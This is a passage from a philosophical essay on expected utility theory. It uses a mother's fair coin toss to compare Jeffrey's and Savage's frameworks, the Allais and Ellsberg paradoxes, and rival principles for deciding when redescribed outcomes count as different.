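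A second axiom, impartiality, lets us compare probabilities. Suppose the mother is equally happy with either winner, at a utility of 1.1, and the dog eating the treat has utility 0. She could hear one of two pieces of news: "either Abbie won the toss or the dog ate the treat", or "either Ben won the toss or the dog ate the treat". If each child has a 40 per cent chance of winning and the dog has a 20 per cent chance of eating the treat, each piece of news has utility 0.44/0.6, or about 0.73. If the coin is loaded, so that Abbie has a 60 per cent chance and Ben 20, the first has utility 0.66/0.8, or about 0.83, and the second 0.22/0.4, or 0.55. She would then rather hear the first, because it makes it less likely that the dog got the treat. So if she is indifferent between the two, she thinks the coin is fair. The axiom requires this test to give the same result whichever proposition replaces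 "the dog ate the treat", so long as she isn't indifferent between that proposition and a win.

Impartiality is less obvious than averaging. The Stanford article quotes Jeffrey's admission: "The axiom is there because we need it". Broome thinks the axiom is unsatisfactory because we can see why it is reasonable only if we assume expected utility theory. But he thinks Savage's test for comparing probabilities is no better in this respect.

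### What Bolker's theorem leaves open

Bolker proved that preferences satisfying these axioms, together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and some conditions on the set of propositions, always have a representation by a probability function and a utility function. But they can have many. If P and U represent an agent's preferences, so do P′ and U′ whenever

U′(A) = (aU(A) + b) / (cU(A) + d) and P′(A) = P(A) × (cU(A) + d),

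where a, b, c and d are numbers such that ad − bc > 0, the factor cU(A) + d is above zero for every proposition A in the ranking, and the probabilities still add up to 1. These are the only alternatives. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory and in Savage's, c is always 0, which leaves only the usual choice of a zero and a unit, U′ = aU + b, and no change in the probabilities.

Suppose that the mother has decided to toss the coin, thinks it fair, and secretly hopes that Abbie wins. Let the toss as a whole have utility 0, heads 1 and tails −1. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.2 and d = 1, we get

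P′(heads) = 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and U′(heads) = 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83,

P′(tails) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and U′(tails) = −1/0.8 = −1.25.

The toss still has utility 0, since 0.6 × 0.83 and 0.4 × 1.25 are both 0.5. The new functions rank everything as the old ones did, as long as no proposition she considers has a utility of −5 or less, which would make the factor zero or negative. We therefore can't tell from her preferences whether she thinks the coin is fair or favours Abbie.

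But a mother without a favourite doesn't have this problem. If U(heads) = U(tails), the factor cU + d is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities can't change, and the coin is fair in every permitted representation. Machina and Diamond had this case in mind, so the problem is less serious for Jeffrey's theory here than it is in general.

Bolker and Jeffrey explained, as Broome reports, that their theory leaves more open than the others because the others have more preferences to work with, including preferences between gambles that may be causally impossible. Preferences about those gambles fix the probabilities and utilities in the other theories. Bolker and Jeffrey's theory does give unique probabilities for preferences whose utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any c other than 0 would then make the factor negative somewhere. Broome finds it unclear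 what such preferences would be like.

How serious the loss is depends on what one thinks preferences are for. Many economists hold that only choices reveal what people believe and want, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is one reason they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. Joyce replies that we should not expect reasonable conditions on preference to determine a person's beliefs. He would add conditions on the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely, and suitable conditions of this kind make the probabilities unique again. Bradley gets the same result by letting the agent rank conditional propositions such as "if A, then B". A post on LessWrong, *Probability is real and value is complex*, counts the looseness as an advantage because in real situations there is some "wiggle room" between what a person believes and wants.

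Jeffrey's theory has another problem, unrelated to uniqueness. Broome illustrates it with two twins who think alike. If both act nicely, each gets 5, and if both act nastily, each gets 1. If only one acts nastily, the nasty twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Each twin does better by being nasty, whatever the other does. But being nice is evidence that the other twin will be nice too, so Jeffrey's theory ranks being nice higher. Broome accepts that this may be a mistake about what to do, but thinks the theory is right about which news would be better to hear. The mother can ignore the problem, because her decision to toss a coin is no evidence about how it will land.

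### Letting utility depend on the state

The remaining response keeps Savage's states but lets an outcome's utility depend on the state. "Ben gets the treat" can then be worth 0.9 on heads and 1.1 on tails while remaining one outcome. This is the coin-conditional utility again, but the coin now appears in the utility function and the outcome descriptions are unchanged. The grid returns to nine cells, all of them possible.

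The cost is that the agent's choices no longer reveal any probabilities. Write u(heads, x) for the utility of x on heads and u(tails, y) for the utility of y on tails. An act that yields x on heads and y on tails has expected utility

P(heads) × u(heads, x) + P(tails) × u(tails, y).

Only the two products affect the ranking. If we make heads more probable and reduce all the utilities on heads to match, nothing changes.

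Suppose one person thinks a coin is fair but values everything nine times as much if it lands heads. Another thinks it lands heads 90 per cent of the time and values things the same whichever way it lands. Each pound is worth one unit of utility to both of them, except that it is worth nine to the first person if the coin lands heads.

| | Fair coin, everything worth nine times as much on heads | 90 per cent heads, equal stakes |
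|---|---|---|
| £10 if heads | ½ × 90 = 45 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| £30 if tails | ½ × 30 = 15 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |
| £90 if tails | ½ × 90 = 45 | 0.1 × 90 = 9 |
| £5 either way | ½ × 45 + ½ × 5 = 25 | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 |

The first column is always five times the second. The same holds for every other bet, since ½ × 9x + ½ × y = 5 × (0.9x + 0.1y). Multiplying all expected utilities by 5 doesn't change their ranking, so the two people will always make the same choices. Paying them for accurate forecasts wouldn't distinguish them either, because a payment on heads is worth nine times as much to the first person, who will therefore do best by forecasting heads at 90 per cent.

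The first person's choices even satisfy all of Savage's axioms, because they are the same as the second person's. Savage's theorem assigns both of them a 90 per cent probability of heads, which is wrong about the first. This probability is unique only if we assume that utility doesn't depend on the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the probabilities in the theorem need not be the agent's actual beliefs, but suggests that they usually best explain the agent's choices. This seems right for someone betting on a horse, but less convincing for someone who has told us that she cares how the coin lands.

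For the mother this is awkward, because she wants to use the coin on account of its fairness. Suppose that she thinks it fair, and that a match between child and coin is worth 1.1 and a mismatch 0.9. If we divide all her utilities on heads by 1.8 and all those on tails by 0.2, and raise the probability of heads to 0.9, following the coin is still worth

0.9 × (1.1/1.8) + 0.1 × (1.1/0.2) = 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.1,

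and giving the treat to Abbie is still worth 0.55 + 0.45 = 1. So her choices are consistent with believing that the coin is heavily loaded in Abbie's favour. We could just ask her whether she thinks it fair, but an economist who trusts only choices can't do that.

This objection came up in the comments on *VNM expected utility theory*, the 2010 LessWrong post about the parent with one car. A reader had proposed a utility function that took into account how the parent's decision led to one child's getting the car. The post's author replied that once utilities depend on the coin, it becomes hard to say what probability is, or at least how it shows in behaviour, and hard to prove von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. He or she recommended Bolker's 1967 paper, *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Probability*, as a theory in which the reader's approach would work, and thought its looser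 utilities and probabilities well worth accepting. The reader saw no need for this, since the proposed function already made good decisions. That is a fair answer from someone who knows their own utilities and probabilities and only wants to act on them, but the theorem matters to someone who has to work them out from preferences.

Others on LessWrong have used the same fact under the name "probability as caring". If one agent puts the chance of heads at 50 per cent and another at 90, we can describe the second as agreeing that the coin is fair but caring nine times as much about what happens on heads as on tails. Their disagreement about facts becomes a difference in values, which may be easier to bargain over. This fails if one of them gives a state zero probability, because that agent would have to be described as not caring what happens there. In the same discussion, a commenter objected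 that the redescription makes sense for making decisions but not for predicting what will happen. Another pointed out that nobody in the example has actually come to care more about heads.

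## If outcomes can be redescribed at will, does expected utility still rule anything out?

So far the outcomes have gained only details that the mother might well care about, such as the fairness of the toss. But expected utility theory does not limit which details an outcome may include. If any detail is allowed, an agent can rank lotteries in practically any way and still maximise expected utility.

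### The triviality proof

Suppose an agent gives every lottery L a number V(L) and prefers lotteries with higher numbers. The numbers can come from anywhere, however foolish. Now replace each outcome x of L with the pair "x, reached through L", and give every such pair the utility V(L). If L yields x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

p₁V(L) + p₂V(L) + … + pₙV(L) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)V(L) = V(L),

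because the probabilities add up to 1. Ranking lotteries by expected utility is therefore the same as ranking them by V.

An earlier example was an agent who adds 1 to the value of any gamble, and so prefers a coin toss that pays 9.40 or 9.60 dollars to a certain 10 dollars. If "9.40, reached through the toss" and "9.60, reached through the toss" each have a utility of 10.50, and the certain 10 dollars has a utility of 10, then the agent maximises expected utility by choosing the toss, even though it gets less money however the coin lands.

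Independence holds in this construction only because it has nothing to apply to. Mixing L with another lottery produces a new lottery whose outcomes have a new tag. The axiom would link L to the new lottery only through a lottery other than L that yields "x, reached through L", and no such lottery can exist.

The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) generalises the proof. The utilities of the pairs for one lottery can differ, as long as they average V(L). In the example, 9.40 could have utility 21 and 9.60 utility 0. An observer can also pick any probabilities for the coin and then choose utilities that average 10.50. The philosopher Lara Buchak calls this "belief and desire proliferation". It makes prediction impossible, because no outcome belongs to more than one option, so we can't infer anything about a third option from a choice between two others.

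The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, since numbers can't represent a cycle. But tagging each outcome with the rejected alternative can remove that requirement too. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. If "tea when the alternative was coffee" has utility 1 and "coffee when the alternative was tea" has utility 0, and so on for the other pairs, this person maximises utility in every choice.

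### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to expected utility theory in 1953. It involves two choices, and we can use an urn with 100 numbered balls to set up the gambles. (Allais's prizes were 100 and 500 million francs. Here they are 1 and 5 million.)

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
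| Near-sure gamble | 5 million | nothing | 1 million |
| 11 per cent ticket | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| 10 per cent ticket | 5 million | nothing | nothing |

People choose between the sure million and the near-sure gamble, and then between the two tickets. According to Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, most take the sure million and the 10 per cent ticket. No utilities for the three amounts of money can produce both choices. Preferring the sure million means that

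u(1 million) > 0.10u(5 million) + 0.01u(0) + 0.89u(1 million).

Subtract 0.89u(1 million) from both sides and add 0.89u(0), and the result is

0.11u(1 million) + 0.89u(0) > 0.10u(5 million) + 0.90u(0),

which means preferring the 11 per cent ticket. The table makes the reason easy to see. Balls 12–100 give both options in each pair the same prize, and on balls 1–11 the two pairs are identical. Savage's sure-thing principle therefore requires the same choice in both.

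Allais thought the common choices were reasonable. He argued that a cautious person has reason to take a certain million, but that this reason doesn't apply when choosing between the two tickets, because neither guarantees a prize. He also argued that a 1 per cent chance of getting nothing matters more psychologically when it stands alone than when it is added to an 89 per cent chance of getting nothing.

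Let u(0) = 0, u(1 million) = 1 and u(5 million) = 1.2. The near-sure gamble is then worth 0.12 + 0.89 = 1.01, so the agent should take it over the sure million. But someone who chooses the near-sure gamble and draws ball 11 has passed up a sure million and got nothing. We can redescribe this as a different outcome from just getting nothing, and give it a utility of −2.

| | Expected utility |
|---|---|
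| Sure million | 1 |
| Near-sure gamble | 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99 |
| 11 per cent ticket | 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0 = 0.11 |
| 10 per cent ticket | 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.12 |

Both common choices now maximise expected utility, as they would with any value below −1 in place of −2. They no longer violate the sure-thing principle, because ball 11 yields different outcomes under the near-sure gamble and the 10 per cent ticket.

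The new outcome doesn't have to involve a feeling. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone near death who makes these choices on behalf of their children. The ball is drawn after the funeral and the procedure is kept secret, so nobody will feel regret, but the person may prefer the sure million anyway. In that case, the description of the outcome should include the fact that the person took an avoidable risk.

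The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described this way out in 1968 without endorsing it, and complained that it meant "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that if nothing limits how outcomes are interpreted, expected utility theory is empty both as a description of behaviour and as a guide to it.

### Three charges and a test

Philosophers have mostly responded to this worry with rules about which differences between outcomes may count. Baccelli and Mongin think these rules don't address what is wrong with redescription, and they raise three objections of their own.

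One is *incompleteness*. The redescription above changes only one cell of the table. But people who take the sure million and see ball 7 have passed up 5 million, and presumably they regret that too. Anyone who explains the choices by regret has to include it wherever it would occur, and the result then depends on how the regrets balance.

Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescription is *trivial*, in a narrower sense than Tversky's, because the sure-thing principle survives the Allais paradox only when its conditions no longer hold. They think a successful defence should show that the principle, together with some of the agent's preferences, implies the puzzling ones. The counterexample would then become evidence for the theory.

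Their last criticism is *insularity*, meaning that people who redescribe outcomes usually ignore economists' formal theories of regret, disappointment and rule-following. Baccelli and Mongin consider this the most important defect, because fixing it might also fix the other two. They therefore test each redescription by developing it with the tools of decision theory and checking whether it still both explains the choices and protects the axiom.

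For Allais's gambles, they try regret first. A simple theory measures regret, for each ball, as the difference between the best utility available on that ball and the utility received, and tells the agent to make the largest possible regret as small as possible. With the utilities above, the largest regret is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 for the sure million, and 1 for the near-sure gamble. So the agent takes the sure million, as Allais would. But the largest regrets for the 11 and 10 per cent tickets are also 0.2 and 1, so the agent takes the 11 per cent ticket, which most people don't. Regret of this kind compares options ball by ball, and therefore obeys the sure-thing principle. (A theory by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden does yield Allais's choices, but it assumes that each option has its own separate draw.)

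Disappointment instead depends on how a prize compares with the other prizes in the same gamble. The decision analyst David Bell proposed subtracting utility according to how far the prize falls short of the gamble's average payout. That average is 1.39 million for the near-sure gamble, 0.11 million for the 11 per cent ticket and 0.5 million for the 10 per cent ticket. Suppose that people lose 2 units of utility if their prize falls more than a million short, and none otherwise. Applied to every cell, this rule subtracts 2 only for ball 11 in the near-sure gamble, so the expected utilities are the same as in the table above.

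(Baccelli and Mongin judge each option by its worst result instead of its average. On their own figures this rule favours the 11 per cent ticket, since its losers fall less far short than those of the 10 per cent ticket. Their claim that disappointment can reproduce Allais's choices is right, but it needs averaging or something like it.)

They conclude that the redescription fails. The theory of regret satisfies the sure-thing principle but doesn't produce Allais's choices. The theory of disappointment produces the choices but violates the principle, because the value of getting nothing on ball 11 depends on what the other balls would have paid. However, it violates the principle only if outcomes are still just amounts of money. Someone who counts "nothing, and more than a million below average" as an outcome can accept both Bell's theory of disappointment and the sure-thing principle. The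 remaining objection is that Bell's rule explains the choices and the principle adds nothing to the explanation.

Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, also argue against the redescription by splitting the draw into two stages. The agent first learns whether the ball is one of the first eleven. If it is, she has 10 chances in 11 of winning 5 million, whether she took the near-sure gamble or the 10 per cent ticket. If she then loses, she will compare nothing with 5 million in both cases, so she seems to have no reason to be disappointed in only one. By the reduction axiom, drawing in two stages can't change what the gambles are worth, so the redescription must be rejected. This is persuasive about disappointment, but less so about risk. She still passed up a sure million if she took the near-sure gamble, but not if she took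 the 10 per cent ticket. Mongin and Baccelli reply in advance that "bygones are bygones", but someone concerned about risk in this way denies that.

### Sen's guests and Ellsberg's urn

Amartya Sen's examples, in which adding an option seems to reverse a choice among the others, fare better under the test. One is the polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake. Another is someone who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Both guests violate the basic condition that an option chosen from a set should also be chosen from any subset that contains it.

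Each example has a formal theory. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura add a norm that rules out some options in each set, such as the largest slice on the plate. Bossert treats "going to tea" as an option with two possible outcomes, tea in a house with cocaine or in one without it. The guest learns which it would be when offered cocaine. These theories cover many similar cases, so Baccelli and Mongin withdraw the charge of insularity, and they find nothing incomplete. But the charge of triviality stands. With two slices left, the guest's earlier choice is the largest and politeness forbids it, so the revised condition doesn't apply.

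Their most favourable verdict concerns a paradox by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both preferences, because if red is more likely than black, then "red or yellow" is more likely than "black or yellow".

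The redescription here starts with the states. The balls are numbered, with ball 1 red, and each state specifies the colours of balls 2 and 3 and which ball is drawn. An agent can then treat uncertainty about the colours differently from uncertainty about the draw. Second-order theories calculate the expected utility of a bet for each possible urn, apply a curved function to each result, and average the transformed values. For example, suppose winning is worth 1, balls 2 and 3 are each as likely to be black as yellow, and the curved function is the square root.

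| Bet | Chance of winning with 0, 1 or 2 black balls | Average chance | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| Black | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.49 |
| Red or yellow | 1, 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.82 |

One black ball is twice as likely as either none or two. The last column gives Ellsberg's preferences because the square root lowers the value of bets whose chances depend on the unknown colours.

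Baccelli and Mongin accept this as a complete explanation backed by a proper theory. But it barely supports redescribing outcomes, since the outcomes are still just winning and losing. The explanation depends instead on the new states and the new rule, which uses expected utility at each stage but is not itself expected utility. In their 2020 paper, they had counted Ellsberg's case as a failure for this reason.

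### Applying the test to the fair toss

Baccelli and Mongin do not apply their test to the mother's coin, but we can. The charge of triviality is weaker against her original three options than against Allais's gambles. With procedure tags on the outcomes, she prefers either child winning the treat fairly to either child simply receiving it. Tossing the coin therefore gives her a better outcome than a direct gift would, whichever way it lands, so dominance, the least disputed part of the sure-thing principle, requires her to prefer the toss. Deriving her choice takes only a ranking of the outcomes, whereas we needed exact utilities to derive Allais's choices.

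Redescribing outcomes as "after a fair toss" covers a fair coin and a fair die, but it leaves open how the mother should value a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. If that coin counts as unfair, the value of the procedure drops from 1.1 to 1 because of a bias nobody would notice. If it counts as nearly fair, she needs a different tag for every bias, each with its own utility.

As for insularity, there is an established theory of fairness, the ex ante rule that multiplies the two children's expected utilities. It gives a coin with a 51 per cent bias 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.2499, almost the ¼ of a fair one, so it handles small biases well. But it violates independence, just as Bell's theory violates the sure-thing principle. Another option is Bradley and Stefánsson's extension of Jeffrey's theory, which lets the value of what happens depend on what could have happened. The mother can maximise desirability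 in it, but they also argue that the extra conditions needed to turn it into standard expected utility theory imply "highly implausible epistemic principles". So a good theory of the fair toss is available, but it isn't the expected utility theory that the redescription was meant to protect. By Baccelli and Mongin's standard, this puts the toss closer to Ellsberg's urn than to Allais's gambles.

### Schwarz's reply

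Schwarz replies that the critics are wrong to start from the assumption that outcomes are amounts of money or other goods, and that anything else is a redescription. People also care about politeness, safety, fairness and predictability. If a utility function represents everything an agent ultimately cares about, it is not a function of goods alone, and a table that lists only money describes the problem incompletely.

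Schwarz thinks the dispute is largely verbal. Economists want to derive regularities such as the law of demand, so they need a utility function over goods that makes predictions by itself. Philosophers want a general account of how beliefs and goals bear on action, which should allow for any goal. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour fits this account, and says that it should. For any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way, and behaving that way is a good means to that goal.

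He also denies that the approach is ad hoc, because we can define an outcome once and for all as a complete possible world, including everything that would be true if the agent chose the option. Such an outcome automatically includes whatever the agent cares about. He answers the charge of insularity by saying, more or less, that he is interested in something else, since theories of regret or disappointment allow too few goals to serve as a general account.

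This answers the charge that outcomes can't legitimately include fairness. I don't think it shows that the dispute is verbal, because Baccelli and Mongin are also asking what rational agents should do, not how to derive the law of demand.

 If a theory permits every choice, it can't tell anyone that a choice was a mistake.

### Fixing the agent's concerns

One way to make the expected utility rule exclude some preferences again is to restrict the utility function. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, does this for Buchak's rival theory, in which agents have an attitude to risk besides their probabilities and utilities, and cautious agents give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. As in the triviality proof, Pettigrew assigns a utility to each pair of an outcome and an option, but he requires it to equal the utility of getting the outcome for certain,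 multiplied by a factor that depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Preferences that fit Buchak's theory then fix the probabilities uniquely.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, objects that the resulting utilities make little sense. Take a cautious agent for whom the factors in a fair toss are 1.5 for the worse prize and 0.5 for the better. If the prizes have utilities of 0 and 1 when received for certain, they have utilities of 0 and 0.5 as results of the toss. But the zero point is arbitrary, so we could equally assign the certain prizes utilities of 2 and 3. As results of the toss, they then have utilities of 3 and 1.5. Losing now has a higher utility than winning, although the agent's preferences between options are the same, so we can't use these utilities to work out which result the agent hopes for.

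The mother's tags are easier to interpret, because we can find out about her concerns without watching her toss coins. We can ask her, or tell her afterwards that the coin was loaded and see whether she minds. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point with chess. We may safely assume that players in a world championship want to win and can see the board, and many moves would then conflict with maximising expected utility. Few scientific hypotheses make predictions without background assumptions either. Mongin, in *Duhemian Themes in Expected Utility Theory*, describes epistemological holism, the general view that scientific statements are tested against observations collectively rather than one by one.

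Baccelli and Mongin draw a less comfortable lesson from the same comparison. A scientist can dismiss an awkward result by saying that the conditions for the test were not met, but even if that is true, the result remains unexplained.

Once the concerns are fixed, though, the theory does rule out some choices. If the mother values a fair toss at 1.1 and a direct gift at 1, she must not fetch the coin when doing so gives the dog more than a 1 in 11 chance of eating the treat. Or suppose someone values getting nothing after passing up a sure million at −2, and we change the near-sure gamble by moving half a percentage point of probability from nothing to the million. The gamble is now worth 0.12 + 0.895 − 0.01 = 1.005, more than the sure million's 1, so this person must take it.

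These predictions are possible because the same outcome appears in several options, which never happens in the triviality proof. Someone who refuses the improved gamble could still claim to maximise expected utility by saying that getting nothing has a utility of −4 when its chance was only half a per cent. Without independent evidence that the person has such a concern, this claim doesn't explain the refusal.

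## Which differences between outcomes should count?

A gambler who says that getting nothing is worth −4 because its chance was only half a per cent seems to be making excuses, but a mother who thinks it better for Ben to win the treat fairly than to be handed it does not. A principle that distinguished these cases would let expected utility theory accept the mother's redescription without accepting every other. Under Broome's principle, a difference counts only if it makes it rational to prefer one outcome to another. His critics would rather let the agent's own desires decide which differences count. Both sides have mostly argued about transitivity, which is simpler than independence and which fewer people are willing to give up.

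### Maurice's holidays

The standard example comes from Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. Yet he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. Choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured to him, not cowardly. No utilities fit these preferences, since home would need a higher utility than Rome, Rome a higher one than mountaineering, and mountaineering a higher one than home.

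His reasons make sense, so we might divide staying at home into two outcomes. Let "home, without cowardice" have utility 4, Rome 3, mountaineering 2, and "home, as a coward" 1. Maurice then picks home over Rome by 4 to 3, Rome over mountaineering by 3 to 2, and mountaineering over home by 2 to 1. He maximises utility in every choice, and his preferences no longer form a cycle.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Splitting "Fiat" into two outcomes, one for each alternative, removes Herb's cycle just as it removed Maurice's. A good principle would presumably allow the split for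 Maurice but not for Herb.

Filipović thinks the usual argument against cyclical preferences can't settle which differences between outcomes should count unless we already assume that outcomes are exchangeable goods, such as shares. Suppose Herb owns Fiat shares. He will pay a small fee to swap them for Volkswagen, another to swap those for Renault, and a third to get Fiat back, so he ends up with his original shares and has paid three fees. But if we let him include the alternative in the description of an outcome, he now has "Fiat when the alternative was Renault", which he can say is better than what he started with.

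### Rational requirements of indifference

Under Broome's principle, two outcomes count as different if and only if some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a *justifier*. If staying at home really is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, Maurice has a justifier. Herb doesn't seem to have one, because the return on Fiat shares is the same whatever else he could have bought.

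Broome also offers a version that restricts preferences instead of descriptions. We may describe outcomes in as much detail as we like, but a *rational requirement of indifference* says that a rational agent must be indifferent between any two that don't differ in a justifier. Herb may distinguish two kinds of Fiat outcome, but he must give them the same utility, so his cycle returns.

Broome regards the two versions as essentially the same condition, and they permit the same preferences. The requirement of indifference fits better with Schwarz's proposal that outcomes are complete possible worlds, because it doesn't involve merging any worlds.

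Either version conflicts with a view of rationality that many decision theorists take from David Hume. On this view no preference is irrational by itself, and people are irrational only if their preferences don't fit together in the way the axioms of expected utility theory require. Broome argues that nobody can hold this view and still have the axioms rule anything out. If any redescription of outcomes is allowed, every pattern of choice can be made to satisfy the axioms. If some redescriptions are forbidden, certain preferences, such as Herb's preference for one kind of Fiat outcome over the other, are irrational by themselves, which contradicts the view.

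### Letting the agent's desires decide

Philip Pettit (1991) starts from the idea that people want outcomes because of their properties. Maurice, for example, objects to staying at home only because it would be cowardly. So two outcomes should count as different if they differ in a property that makes the agent want or avoid them. Expected utility theory doesn't list these properties, so Pettit concludes that it is incomplete and has to be supplemented with our ordinary understanding of why people want things. Filipović points out that Pettit also thought his view made decision theory non-practical, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the theory to guide choices.

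James Dreier (1996) proposes a test that the agent can fail. He calls a preference *non-practical* if nobody could ever act on it. For example, Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and "home, without cowardice", because staying at home becomes cowardly as soon as mountaineering is the alternative. But he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask himself whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. Transitivity requires him to say yes, because he prefers cowardice-free home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering. Redescribing the outcomes doesn't clear him of intransitivity if he says no, if he never noticed the cycle, or if he noticed it but doesn't care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home.

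Mamou (2020) later proposed that decision theory applies only once the description of the outcomes includes every detail that matters to the agent. Someone who has broken an axiom then can't escape by adding details, because all the relevant ones are already there. A separate theory is needed to assess whether the description is acceptable. Mamou argues that if this were also part of decision theory, we couldn't tell whether someone had violated an axiom or merely described the outcomes badly.

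### Fairness, excitement and heads

We can apply these principles to three mothers who each toss a coin. One wants the child who gets the treat to have won it fairly. Another enjoys the suspense and would toss the coin even if she didn't care about fairness. A third likes coins to land heads, for no further reason.

| What she cares about | Broome | Pettit | Dreier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair win | Counts if it really is better than a gift | Counts if she wants the result for its fairness | Counts if she prefers a fair win to a gift, even where nobody could offer her the choice |
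| Excitement | Counts if it makes things better | Counts if she wants the toss for its excitement | Counts if she prefers an exciting win to a dull one |
| Heads rather than tails | Doesn't count | Counts if she wants the coin to show heads | Counts if she prefers "Ben gets it, heads" to "Ben gets it, tails" |

Mamou's proposal also admits all three, provided that they matter to the mother concerned.

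For the fair-minded mother, Broome's answer depends on the ethical question of whether a fair procedure makes it better that Ben has the treat. If it does, the tag "after a fair toss" marks a real difference, and she may assign utilities of 1.1 and 1. If it doesn't, she must give both outcomes the same utility and has no reason to toss. Her sincere belief in fairness isn't enough. Dreier asks only about her preferences, but he can still reject her redescription. If she insists on tossing but, when asked about the results, sees no advantage in a fair win over a gift, the redescription doesn't represent anything she cares about.

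Suppose that, for the mother who likes heads, giving the treat to either child is worth 1.1 if the coin shows heads and 1 if it shows tails, while waste is still worth 0. Since she tosses the coin whichever option she takes, each of her three options is worth 1.05, and she has no reason to let the coin decide. But a coin loaded to land heads 90 per cent of the time would raise the value of every option to 1.09, and to get it she would accept a risk of almost 4 per cent that the dog eats the treat. Broome's requirement of indifference would forbid this, because heads and tails don't differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer either. She must give both cases the same utility, so she shouldn't accept any risk for a loaded coin.

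The same requirement is a problem for the coin-conditional utilities from earlier, on which Abbie's getting the treat is worth 1.1 on heads and 0.9 on tails. If the two outcomes differ only in how the coin landed, they must have equal utility, and a mother with these preferences loses her reason to follow the coin. If she had promised to follow it, she would have a reason again, since breaking her word is plausibly a justifier. Whether Broome's principle allows a given set of utilities can therefore depend on the situation.

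### Which feelings count?

Excitement is harder for Broome to handle than fairness or the coin landing heads. Enjoyment seems to make an outcome better, so a mother who enjoys the suspense should have a justifier. But then it is unclear which other feelings count.

Filipović raises this problem by changing Maurice's reasons. Suppose that if Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly watching it after turning down the chance to climb one. His preferences are the same as before, but his reason is now silliness instead of cowardice. Broome elsewhere rejects a redescription when comparing an outcome with another only brings different considerations to mind, without making the outcome better or worse. Filipović suspects that Broome would also reject redescribing Maurice's outcome in terms of silliness, but can't be certain. To find out whether the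 outcome has become worse, we need to know whether Maurice may reasonably treat it as worse, which is what we were supposed to learn from the principle.

If silliness counts, it is hard to explain why Herb's hatred of certain pairings doesn't, since both are unpleasant feelings produced by a particular alternative. Broome would then need a list of the feelings that rationality allows. If silliness doesn't count, Maurice may ask why he should obey a rule that makes him ignore something he minds.

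This seems more damaging for silliness than for excitement. A feeling that a person actually has can make an afternoon better or worse, whatever caused it, so Broome could count both Maurice's embarrassment and the mother's thrill. He would then have to count Herb's hatred as well, if Herb really suffers from it. But Herb was supposed to care only about returns. If he does, his redescription fails even under Pettit's principle, because the two kinds of Fiat outcome don't differ in return. If he cares about something else too, his preferences are odd but no longer so clearly irrational.

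The objection to the desire-based principles is that they rule out too little. Herb can pass Dreier's test if he has a non-practical preference for "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" over both Volkswagen and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", which is quite likely given his feelings. Filipović thinks this doesn't make his choices any less circular. Mamou's proposal has the same problem, since the pairings matter to Herb and so belong in a complete description from the start.

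Filipović attributes the problem to what he calls *double evaluation*, in which the agent's interests determine both which outcomes there are and how they rank. If someone ranks an outcome in two different places, they usually have a reason for doing so, and that reason also justifies treating it as two outcomes.

One might ban tags that only mention the alternative, such as "when the alternative was Renault". Filipović replies with another version of Herb, who thinks that Italian car shares will do worse than German ones because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War. This example is less convincing because Herb's new reason is a belief about returns. If returns are all he wants, his preferences require him to expect more from Volkswagen than from Fiat, more from Renault than from Volkswagen, and more from Fiat than from Renault. These expectations are inconsistent,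 so the fault is in his beliefs, and we can find it without a rule about outcomes.

### Leaving the outcomes alone

Filipović concludes that the search for a principle is futile. Principles based on the agent's interests permit too much, and all others need a separate theory of what people may reasonably care about. Such a theory will depend heavily on circumstances, because whether staying at home is cowardly depends partly on what people around Maurice regard as cowardly. Two people with the same preferences and reasons could then differ in rationality because they live in different places. It also becomes harder to say why anyone should want transitive preferences. If the correct description leaves out something the agent cares about, obeying transitivity may not benefit them by their own standards.

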